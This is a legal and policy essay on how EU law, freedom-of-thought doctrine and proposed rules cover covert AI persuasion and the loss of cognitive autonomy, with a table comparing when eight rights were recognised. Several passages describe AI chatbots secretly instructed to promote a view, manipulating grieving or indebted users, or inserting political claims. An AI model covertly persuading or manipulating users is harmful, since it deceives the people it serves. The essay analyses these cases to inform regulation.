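The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Two of the bans, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern influence. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists them among the European rules relevant to manipulative design. Point (a) has three main elements: a prohibited technique, a distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Suppose a company released the covert basic income chatbot in Europe with the same hidden instruction.

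The technique must be subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Users can see the chatbot's arguments, so they are not subliminal. A regulator could call the chatbot deceptive because the company hid its purpose. The company would reply that its arguments were accurate and that no law requires a chatbot to be neutral.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This is difficult to show for the chatbot because it gives people more information about basic income, even if the selection is one-sided, and it mainly changes their opinions. If some users did vote differently, nobody could identify them.

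Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble refers to important effects on health or financial interests. A person who has become slightly more sceptical of basic income has suffered neither, so the chatbot would probably fall outside point (a) even if a regulator proved the other elements. The American policy on subliminal broadcasts, by contrast, did not require proof that the broadcasts worked.

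Point (b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The technique need not be deceptive. If the company instead instructed the chatbot to push expensive loans on users who had mentioned unpaid rent, point (b) would probably apply.

It might not apply if the chatbot talked grieving users into buying a €40 course. Grief may not count as a social situation, and €40 is not a significant loss for most people, though the company would earn €40 million from a million sales. Point (a) mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether many small losses add up to significant harm.

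The Act therefore mostly does not restrict covert persuasion that changes opinions or does each person little harm. EU rules on political advertising, which require labels, might cover some political cases. Even when Article 5 applies, the Act itself gives someone who has been harmed no claim for compensation, though she can complain to a regulator, which can impose large fines.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

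On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. Its new bans would not require significant harm, so they could cover some of the small losses that Article 5 misses.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid businesses to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new one would cover any business with an online interface. The proposal would also ban ten practices in all circumstances. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian report on a leaked draft, these include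 false claims that a product is scarce, constant pressure to reverse a decision, and suggestions that refusing an offer is a mistake.

Article 17, on addictive design, covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and "certain AI interactions" (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Users could switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or should have foreseen would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group EDRi, fears that the switches will become as tiresome as cookie banners and that companies will cite them to defend manipulation.

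*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposed Act treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could therefore apply when a chatbot manipulates someone into staying, even if they buy nothing. The leaked draft had specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships, such as AI companions. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the Act and a separate proposal to protect children online are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. If they pass, EU law will name addictive design as a harmful practice without naming the interest it harms.

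The Digital Fairness Act would cover some chatbot conversations but not others. Like a website, a chatbot can falsely say that only two rooms are left or ask a customer five times to reconsider. But legislators wrote most of the rules with screens and buttons in mind, so a court might have to decide whether an argument made in conversation is part of an "interface". An accurate and persuasive argument for buying something would probably remain lawful.

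The proposal also covers only practices by businesses towards consumers. It would probably not cover the covert basic income chatbot, because the chatbot promotes a policy and does not sell anything.

Protection for vulnerable people is narrower than it might have been. Consumers could count as vulnerable because of a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary tiredness or loneliness might not, although both can change how people respond to pressure, as Domínguez de Olazábal points out. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on personalised advertising does not appear to contain one, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

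### Free speech and respect for listeners

Some people might want to go further and recognise a right against AI persuasion, perhaps based on freedom of thought, but such a right would restrict speech that does people good. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation they tested themselves. A ban on highly persuasive AI would forbid those conversations and deprive small charities of a cheap way to compete with richer ones.

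The right would also patronise listeners. People change their minds when they hear new facts, and a regulator who treats this as an injury assumes they cannot think for themselves. Someone would have to decide how persuasive is too persuasive, and governments would be tempted to apply the limit to views they dislike.

This objection is convincing against any rule that measures how far a chatbot changes people's minds, but much weaker against a rule that companies must disclose when they have instructed a chatbot to promote a view or product. Like the label on an advertisement, disclosure gives users a fact they need to judge for themselves. It doesn't ban any argument or require a regulator to decide who is right. A company can hardly oppose such disclosure on the grounds that it is defending users' judgement.

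The notice would have to state the purpose, because telling people only that a machine wrote the message may achieve little. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Disclosure also would not help listeners spot false claims, which they missed even in open debate. Existing rules against misleading advertising can deal with false claims about products, but false political claims are mostly lawful, and banning them would again raise the objection about government control.

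A company could also avoid the duty by training a model to favour its views instead of explicitly instructing it to do so. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly put the same questions to chatbots and look for politicised changes in the answers. Auditors could catch a sudden shift this way, whatever its cause. They would struggle more to assess a model that had favoured one side from the beginning, because they would first have to agree on what a neutral answer looks like.

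## Cognitive autonomy: the interest in thinking for oneself

A chatbot can weaken someone's judgement even when nobody is using it to change her mind. Suppose a student has a chatbot solve every problem in her maths course. The chatbot has no hidden instructions and its answers are correct, so nobody has deceived or manipulated her. At the end of the year she may still be unable to solve the problems herself.

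Cognitive autonomy is the ability and opportunity to form beliefs and make decisions through one's own thinking. It covers two interests. The first is freedom from interference with one's thoughts, for example by a government that punishes dissent or a company that manipulates its customers. The second is keeping the skill and habit of judging for oneself when a machine would do it instead. International human rights law has recognised freedom from interference since 1948, but no comparable right protects the skill of judging for oneself, which people can give up willingly.

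### An absolute right that courts rarely use

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights repeats this right in its own Article 18 and binds the states that ratify it. *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* (Yildirim-Vranckaert, 2024) recounts that a Lebanese amendment left out the word "thought" during the drafting. The Soviet delegate objected that science deserved the same protection as religion, and René Cassin of France agreed, calling freedom of thought "the basis and the origin of all other rights". The word stayed in the text, but the drafters never defined it.

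The right is absolute. A state may restrict how people express or practise their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but it may never interfere with the thoughts themselves, even in an emergency. In *Think Again* (2025), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) adds that the right covers thought on all matters, not only religion. It takes this from the UN Human Rights Committee's 1993 commentary on the covenant.

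Lawyers usually divide the right to freedom of thought into three parts: people may keep their thoughts private, nobody may manipulate their thoughts, and nobody may punish them for their thoughts alone. Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull use this division in *Freedom of Thought* (2024), a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI. They can cite very few cases. In 1997 a European human rights body remarked on how broad the concept of thought was. In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court found the country's version of the right relevant to a dispute about political parties profiling voters.

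More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, according to *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed's (2021) report as the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief. Yet the Human Rights Committee had decided complaints about violations of this freedom under other rights, with one possible exception, and the European Court of Human Rights had also avoided the question. *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) suggests two reasons. Lawyers may have regarded the right as mainly symbolic, because nobody could observe a violation inside someone's head. Other rights also seemed to give enough protection. For example, a prisoner whom the police torture into confessing can rely on the ban on torture.

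Absolute protection also makes the right awkward to apply. If a speaker's words violated a listener's freedom of thought, the listener would always have to win, because the law allows limits on expression but none on freedom of thought. A court that defined manipulation broadly could therefore ban much ordinary argument.

Shaheed's report was the first attempt within the UN to set out the whole right. He added a fourth part, a duty on states to create an environment where people can think freely. ODIHR links this to education and access to information. To separate manipulation from ordinary influence, he suggested considering whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, whether the influencer abused a power imbalance, and whether the influencer intended or caused harm.

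The maths student consented and knew exactly what the chatbot was doing, so she would have a weak case on the first two points. Shaheed records the view of humanist organisations that thinking is also a skill people must learn and have the chance to develop. That comes closest to her problem, but he presents it as one view of what "thought" means.

### What cognitive liberty adds

The criminal law scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz called for a revival of this "forgotten" right in 2014 because of advances in neurotechnology. Alegre applied it to personalised political advertising in 2017, and Nita Farahany defended a right to think freely in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). Much of this work now uses the term cognitive liberty, which Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Cognitive Liberty* divides into mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Radsch's *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty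 in the Age of Corporate AI* (2026) extends the idea to everyday assistants that finish people's emails.

These writers define thought differently. Farahany told Shaheed's inquiry that thoughts have rich or substantive content, unlike emotions and preferences. Others replied that emotions are part of thinking. A chatbot that merely made a customer anxious might not infringe the absolute right under Farahany's definition, while even ordinary advertising might violate it under the broader one. Some scholars would also count diaries and search histories as thought. If a conversation with a chatbot also counted, the police could never read it, even in a murder inquiry. Shaheed recognized that absolute protection would cause such difficulties.

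Cognitive liberty does little to protect the maths student. Self-determination includes deciding which tools to think with, so it protects her choice to use the chatbot as much as a choice not to.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Researchers have begun to measure how using AI affects people's own abilities. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

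That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore tested everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the control group 89%.

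The results seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. However, participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who wanted hints may already have been more interested in fractions. The researchers also tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so the experiment did not measure their abilities a week later.

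For longer periods, the best evidence comes from schools and colleges. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which are much harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to the graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

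Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at supervised tests, where students could not use AI. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, again relative to graph problems, had fallen by 25%. That would mean a drop from, say, 60% right to about 53%. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose sharply. The data do not show who used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason why students would do worse on word problems when supervised and better when unsupervised.

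A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) supports the same conclusion. Rismanchian and colleagues report that unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised about 1,000 students' scores in maths practice by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. Liu and colleagues report that a version that worked as a tutor did less damage.

Most of these people were failing to learn something rather than losing a skill they already had. There is less evidence about experts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies at several centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This result matters because a missed adenoma can be fatal, but other things may have changed over the same period. The paper also cites a randomised trial by Shen and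 Tamkin (2026), in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

Other results are weaker or show no loss. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people while they had it, but detected no later decline and no lasting learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The researchers randomised the cost of help, not who received it, so some of the difference may arise because people who needed help were more likely to ask for it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that the recent experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. The experiments do give good reason to think that people learn less when a chatbot supplies the answers.

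### Accepting answers without checking them

A person can keep a skill but stop using it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people questions that careless readers are likely to get wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

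Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. In another experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question how they had done. Payment and feedback improved performance, but accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right.

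Trusting a source that is usually right can be sensible, and today's chatbots seldom fail such puzzles unless instructed to. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that people have stopped judging for themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) instead studies whether people would still withhold an answer. AI advice made them less willing to do so, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. Knowing when one does not know is a large part of judgement, so this result is more worrying than a few wrong answers to trick questions.

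### Disempowerment in real conversations

Laboratory tasks are short and somewhat artificial. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use its chatbot Claude in daily life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

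Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to a romantic partner and came back after each reply for the next one. A few later regretted sending such messages and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

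Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to other conversations. A company that trained its model on these ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Conversations with these risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why.

The study provides little evidence on whether Claude's users are losing the ability to think for themselves, because the researchers saw single conversations and measured outcomes rather than abilities. Under Sharma and colleagues' useful test, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. By this test, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over her life. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a definition of disempowerment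 that excludes most reliance on AI, but the distinction is sound, because a law that tried to preserve every human skill would be absurd.

### Why consent makes a right difficult

Rights usually protect people from what others do to them, but the maths student did this to herself through a series of reasonable decisions. Under the will theory of rights, she could waive any right she had. The interest theory allows for a right that nobody can waive, but someone would then have to owe her a matching duty. A company that withheld correct answers from an adult for her own good would be overriding the judgement it was trying to protect.

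It is also unclear whether the company exploits her. It profits from her reliance, as a taxi firm profits from people who never learn to drive. That becomes exploitation if it harms her or if she would reject the arrangement once she understood it. A student who wants to become an engineer would probably reject it, but a shopkeeper who needs to solve one equation for her tax return probably wouldn't.

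People may not notice the loss of cognitive autonomy in time to object. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers then handed them the other one. Most failed to notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. If people cannot reliably recognise their own choices, they will not often complain when a machine chooses for them.

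The case for a legal duty is stronger when one person's reliance on AI harms someone else. Companies often say people will supervise AI systems, but this assumes the supervisors can tell when the AI is wrong, as the researcher Zana Buçinca pointed out to Time (2026). A patient whose doctor no longer spots adenomas unaided never agreed to the doctor's reliance on AI. A hospital could owe that patient a duty to maintain its doctors' skills, and nobody would need to decide whether the doctors had a right to think for themselves.

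### Proposals and the nearest existing duties

Several people and organisations want the law or public policy to do more, though they are not all trying to protect the same thing:

- Shaheed asked the UN's human rights bodies in 2021 to clarify freedom of thought, including through a new general comment (an official interpretation). Alegre and Shull repeated the request in 2024.
- The signatories of DataEthics.eu's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* (2026) want governments and companies to protect people from manipulative AI, and rely on Article 18. They include Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who steered the AI Act through it.
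- An opinion piece, Madras Courier's *As AI Rapidly Proliferates*, calls for a fundamental right to think.
- The World Economic Forum's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* (2026) recommends design standards, education policy and institutional safeguards instead of a new right.
- Liu and colleagues want developers to build AI that considers users' long-term abilities and sometimes holds back, as a good mentor does.

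The first two proposals mainly concern interference. A right to think seems to cover the skill too, but it is unclear what respecting it would require. A right to decide without AI would be precise enough for an employer to know what it required. It could let a doctor form her own diagnosis before seeing the machine's, or let an employee refuse to have an AI assistant draft her reports. But it would help only people who wanted to decline.

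Existing law comes closest to protecting the skill of thinking for oneself in education. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires education to aim at the full development of the human personality, and most states compel children to attend school. A school that let chatbots do its pupils' work would be failing in an existing duty. Adults have less protection. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, but it protects the loan applicant rather than the bank clerk who no longer thinks applications through.

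The law therefore already names freedom from interference and mainly lacks a test for manipulation, which a court or the Human Rights Committee could supply without a new treaty. The interest in keeping one's own judgement is much further from being recognised. Schools, medical regulators and perhaps laws on children's chatbots will probably protect parts of it well before any court names it. California's SB 1119, most of which takes effect in July 2027, will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop AI companions from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Legislators could write a similar rule to stop AI systems from encouraging children to rely on them for homework.

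Cavalli would not expect a right to do more than this. He argues that nobody thinks independently of other people and surroundings, so autonomy is an ongoing process that depends on a person's environment. He would keep individual rights, such as informed consent, but also pay attention to the conditions in which people form their preferences. This fits the evidence on learning, since the same student can end up with different abilities depending on whether a tutor gives hints or a chatbot gives answers.

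### Writing, calculators and the same old fear

People have worried about this before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful. The king was partly right, because few people now memorise long poems, but hardly anyone would give up books to get that ability back. Calculators later raised similar fears about arithmetic. Predictions of a general decline in thinking have a poor record.

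Shaw and Nave reply that a calculator takes over one defined task, while a person who surrenders to a chatbot lets it make the judgement. The difference is real but less sharp than they suggest, since many people use chatbots only for defined tasks. Liu and colleagues give the more practical answer that a child who never learns fractions cannot go on to algebra, so a tool that is harmless to an adult may stop a child from learning what comes next. Many schools teach arithmetic before they allow calculators for the same reason.

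The objection is most persuasive against predictions that AI will make everyone worse at thinking. It does not explain the falling scores on supervised maths tests, and it does little to ease concerns about doctors and others who must catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers still need a trial that assigns adults to use AI or go without it for many months, then tests them some weeks after that period ends.

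## What the cases share and where they differ

The table roughly compares the eight cases, from computer records to cognitive autonomy, by date. For each case, it gives the year of the first published warning, the first documented exploitation, the first time the law named the interest, the first enforceable rule and the first enforcement of that rule. Each date is the earliest from any country, and the lag is the time from the first documented exploitation to the first enforceable rule. A question mark means that people could reasonably dispute the date, and "none" means no documented instance by early December 2026.

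| Interest | Warning | Exploitation | Naming | Enforceable rule | Enforcement | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over computer records | 1961 | 1967 | 1970? | 1973 | By 1979 | 6 |
| Leaving one's past behind | 2009? | 2006? | 1983? | 2014? | 2014 | 8? |
| Freedom from subliminal influence | 1957 | None that worked | None | 1964 | 1974? | No lag |
| Freedom from genetic discrimination | 1995? | 1970s? | 2008? | 2008? | By 2015 | 30 or more? |
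| Privacy of brain data | 2017 | 2023? | 2021 | 2021? | 2023 | −2? |
| Not having one's attachment exploited | 1966 | 2020? | 2026? | 2026 | None | 6? |
| Knowing when an AI system is persuading | 2017? | 2025? | None | 2025? | None | 0? |
| Keeping one's own judgement | Antiquity? | Unclear | None | None | None | No lag |

Only the Swedish lag, in the first row, has no question mark. It starts before the census protest of 1970, with a private company that used Sweden's rules on public documents to microfilm information from people's applications to a housing authority, put it on a computer and offered it for sale. Kurt Hugosson, a new member of parliament who had run Gothenburg's statistics office, raised the matter in late 1967. The justice minister agreed that combining records could endanger privacy but proposed no change to the law. The government set up two inquiries in April 1969,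 and parliament passed the Data Act in April 1973. Ilshammar concludes that everyday episodes like this one started the process and that the census protest sped it up. Counting from the protest would give a lag of about three years, half the real one.

Other countries took much longer to legislate for the same technology. France passed its law in January 1978, according to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980*. González Fuster records that privacy bills introduced in the British parliament between 1969 and 1971 did not become law, and that Britain had no data protection act until 1984. A census alarmed the Dutch at about the same time as one alarmed the Swedes, but the Dutch law dates from 1989. Someone who had predicted the harm perfectly in 1967 could still have been wrong by sixteen years about when a law would pass.

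Enforcement is also hard to date. *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (von Brunken, 1979) reports that by 1979 Sweden's Data Inspection Board had received about 20,000 licence applications and dealt with 18,000, about two-thirds of them by a simplified procedure. Licensing on that scale shows that people obeyed the act, but it is weaker evidence of enforcement than a fine or a court order. The American entry for 1974 is weaker still, because the FCC condemned subliminal broadcasts without punishing anyone.

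### Disputed dates and outliers

Genetic discrimination has the longest lag, but its length depends almost entirely on how one describes the harm. The lag in the table starts with the compulsory sickle cell tests of the 1970s. If only modern tests count, Congress acted before the practice had spread.

The right to be forgotten has the opposite problem, because it is unclear when the rule began. The table counts from 2006, when a border guard found Andrew Feldmar's article, to the European judgment of 2014. But the Court was interpreting a directive from 1995, so a lawyer could argue that the rule was eleven years older than the harm. Google also gained nothing in particular from Feldmar's trouble, so the word "exploitation" fits this case only loosely. The naming date is 1983, when a Paris court accepted a right to oblivion, before web search engines existed.

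For brain data, whether the lag is negative or positive depends on which law is counted. Chile's amendment came two years before the Emotiv ruling, the closest thing to a documented abuse, so the lag is minus two years. Critics who see the amendment as only an instruction to Congress would start from Colorado's 2024 law instead. The lag would then be plus one year, and a court would have enforced the interest before any statute protected it.

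The lag for attachment is six years if exploitation began when XiaoIce's developers described their engagement target, and one year if it began with the Harvard study of goodbyes. For covert persuasion, the EU's ban on manipulative AI began to apply three months before Grok started inserting claims about South Africa. The table lists this lag as zero, which overstates the EU's protection because the ban does not cover most covert persuasion.

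These disputes have less effect on the time from warning to rule. Seven of the cases have a rule. In six of them, the time ranges from four years for brain data to thirteen for genetic discrimination, while attachment took sixty. The median of the seven is eight years. Weizenbaum gave his warning in 1966, when nobody was selling artificial companions, so legislators would have had nobody to regulate. Plato's worry about writing is older still, but it is so general that almost any later technology could seem to confirm it.

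### Whether rights come only after exploitation

*Rights from Wrongs*, by the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz, is the best-known statement of this claim. It traces rights to people's experience of injustice. The claim does not hold universally. The law followed the harm in three of the eight cases (Swedish computer records, the right to be forgotten and attachment). In three others (genetic discrimination, brain data and covert persuasion by AI), the law came before the harm, or at least before the practice was common. Parliament's ban on subliminal broadcasting addressed a harm that never came. No law yet protects the interest in keeping one's own judgement, so that case is not evidence for or against the claim.

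If defenders of the claim count older abuses, such as the Nazis' use of population records or Indiana's sterilisation law, as the same harm, the claim can no longer be refuted. People had tried almost every way of mistreating others by 1970, so every law would follow some wrong. The claim would then be no help to a forecaster trying to predict the next technique.

The claim that law follows injury could be narrowed to fundamental rights. Statutes may come early, on this view, but a society recognises a fundamental right only once it has felt the injury. Data protection fits well, because the article in the EU Charter came thirty years after Hesse's act. Chile does not fit, unless its amendment created no right at all, as some of its critics think. A weaker claim is consistent with all eight cases. Exploitation makes legal action more likely and gives lawmakers a clearer idea of what to prohibit,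 but they sometimes act earlier, on a credible prediction.

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu, who cites Dershowitz, argues that the human rights problems people already recognise in AI are probably the easiest ones. He is more worried about those nobody has identified, and he wants people to search for them continuously and systematically. If the unqualified version is true and rights can come only from wrongs, such early warning would be pointless because it could not change the law.

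### The cases that nobody remembers

We can study all eight cases because they left behind statutes, judgments or campaign documents. Warnings that never came true usually leave far fewer records, as do exploited interests that no one campaigned to protect. A forecaster who learns only from well-documented cases will therefore overestimate how often warnings come true and how often the law responds.

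Failed warnings are easy to find. Ilshammar describes a 1966 Swedish novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén in which computers relieve people of thinking and working until the international network breaks down and most of the population dies. Alfvén was an eminent scientist and was later among the first to warn of the dangers of nuclear power, so his reputation gave readers no reason to discount the story. Wilson Bryan Key found the word "sex" hidden in portraits of politicians, but nobody has shown that this won them any votes. The fear that calculators would ruin people's minds changed how schools teach arithmetic but did not lead to a legal right.

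Companies have also exploited some interests for decades without the law stepping in. Examples are true gossip in New York newspapers, visible advertisements that play on people's anxieties, and life insurers' use of genetic tests, which GINA does not cover. These three are easy to name only because each is closely related to a better-known success, so they correct the bias only slightly.

Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, points out that international organisations long neglected South Asia's roughly 250 million Dalits, once called untouchables. Carpenter (2007), in *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, asked humanitarian workers about another neglected harm, the stigma against children born of wartime rape. Neither case involves new technology, but both show that serious harm to many people does not guarantee a human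 rights campaign. Carpenter also describes the reverse in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, where campaigners set out to ban "killer robots", which did not then exist, but passed over depleted uranium munitions that were said to be harming thousands of people.

A better sample would start from warnings and then check what happened. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did this for health scares, as Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains. He took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, identified by an earlier researcher, and judged a generation later whether each warning had been right. Even this method misses warnings that never became controversial. A list's purpose also affects which cases it includes. Most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports are hazards that people warned about and nobody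 prevented, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Reports with that title were bound to collect ignored warnings, so their proportion is weak evidence of how often warnings are ignored in general.

The same bias affects the lags. An average can include only lags that have ended, and the longest have not ended yet. Warren and Brandeis complained about gossip columns in 1890, and New Yorkers are still waiting for a legal remedy 136 years later. Adding that case to the table would change the average more than any correction to the other dates.

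### What came before legal action

A law does not need a named victim, although campaigners often say it does. Sweden's Data Act, Britain's ban on subliminal broadcasting, Chile's amendment and Article 5 of the AI Act all came about without a comparable one. Three of the eight cases did have named victims before the first enforceable rule: Mario Costeja González for search engines, Terri Sergeant for genetic discrimination, and Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine for AI companions. The two teenagers' deaths influenced American laws much more plainly than they influenced the Chinese measures that came first.

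A company or agency that people could blame was more common. In five cases it was known before the relevant rule: Statistics Sweden, Google, Vicary's business, the Burlington Northern railway and Character.AI. Emotiv does not count because Girardi sued it after Chile had changed its constitution. But the makers of chatbots that do students' homework are also well known, and no law protects the students' judgement.

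The length of the causal chain, which Bob mentions, may explain more. Victims who have won international support could typically show a short, clear chain between the person responsible and the violation. A search for Costeja's name led straight to the auction notices, and a railway that secretly tests its workers' blood acts on them directly. A student who cannot follow a calculus course because a chatbot did her algebra two years earlier has to prove a much longer chain, which includes several of her own actions.

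Harm to children preceded the rule in only one case, attachment. The falling scores on supervised maths tests would be a second case if legislators respond to them. Children have influenced what the laws say more than how many there are, since California and New York gave minors protections they have not given adults.

An older right or rule was available in all eight cases. The German judges had the right of personality, the European Court had the directive, and even the maths student can point to freedom of thought. Because an older rule was also available where nothing happened, its presence cannot help predict which interests will gain protection. The cases differ in how far a court must stretch the old rule.

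Seven of the eight cases, all but cognitive autonomy, had a willing court or legislator. This is close to circular, since no law passes without people willing to pass it. The feature is useful only if a forecaster can identify those people beforehand. Louise Slaughter would have been easy to identify in 1995, but she needed thirteen years to get GINA passed. William Dawson was just as visible in 1957, and Congress never passed a ban. Bob argues that new human rights emerge much as other policies do, so a forecaster should ask who will organise against a proposal as well as who supports it. Business groups delayed GINA for years, whereas hardly any company in Chile had brain data to defend. Bob offers his account as a framework and leaves others to test it.

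These counts cannot establish a cause. The eight cases are few, chosen by hand and mostly American or European. They also influenced one another, as when the American committee of 1973 read Sweden's report. Another reader might also judge the cases differently, for example on whether Vicary's machine belongs in the same group as Google. The counts are most useful as a list of things to check in a new case.

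### Whether general clauses make forecasting unnecessary

The German and Chilean cases suggest that a country can do without forecasts if its judges can apply broad enough rights. The judges in both countries relied mainly on guarantees that were older than the technology in dispute. The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach. In 1978 it called its convention a "living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions.

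Having courts apply a broad existing right has advantages. Judges see an actual dispute, so they are less likely to ban a technique that doesn't work, as legislators did with subliminal messages. A broad right also covers techniques that no forecaster thought of, and because the right already exists, using it doesn't add to rights inflation. Custers (*New digital rights*, 2022) would like lawyers to imagine new rights from scratch, but accepts that broad wording has helped the old ones to last and that the gaps they leave may not be large.

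The German census case is also unusually favourable to the argument. The injunction came quickly because a published statute set out what officials would do and when, and every resident knew about it. Companies rarely give such notice. Costeja waited more than four years from his complaint to the judgment, and by October 2026 Arve Hjalmar Holmen still had no ruling on ChatGPT's false accusation. In the United States, William Prosser sorted the privacy claims that courts had accepted into four types in 1960, one of them for publishing embarrassing private facts. Judges had developed these claims case by case, much as Warren and Brandeis had hoped, but seventy years had passed since their article.

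Waiting for a case also puts the burden on whoever brings it. The plaintiff must know what happened, be able to prove it, and have the money or backing to continue. Girardi was a former senator backed by a campaign. People whose chatbot is secretly steering them will rarely know they have a reason to sue. Even a good case can end before a court resolves the legal question, as Megan Garcia's did when Character.AI settled.

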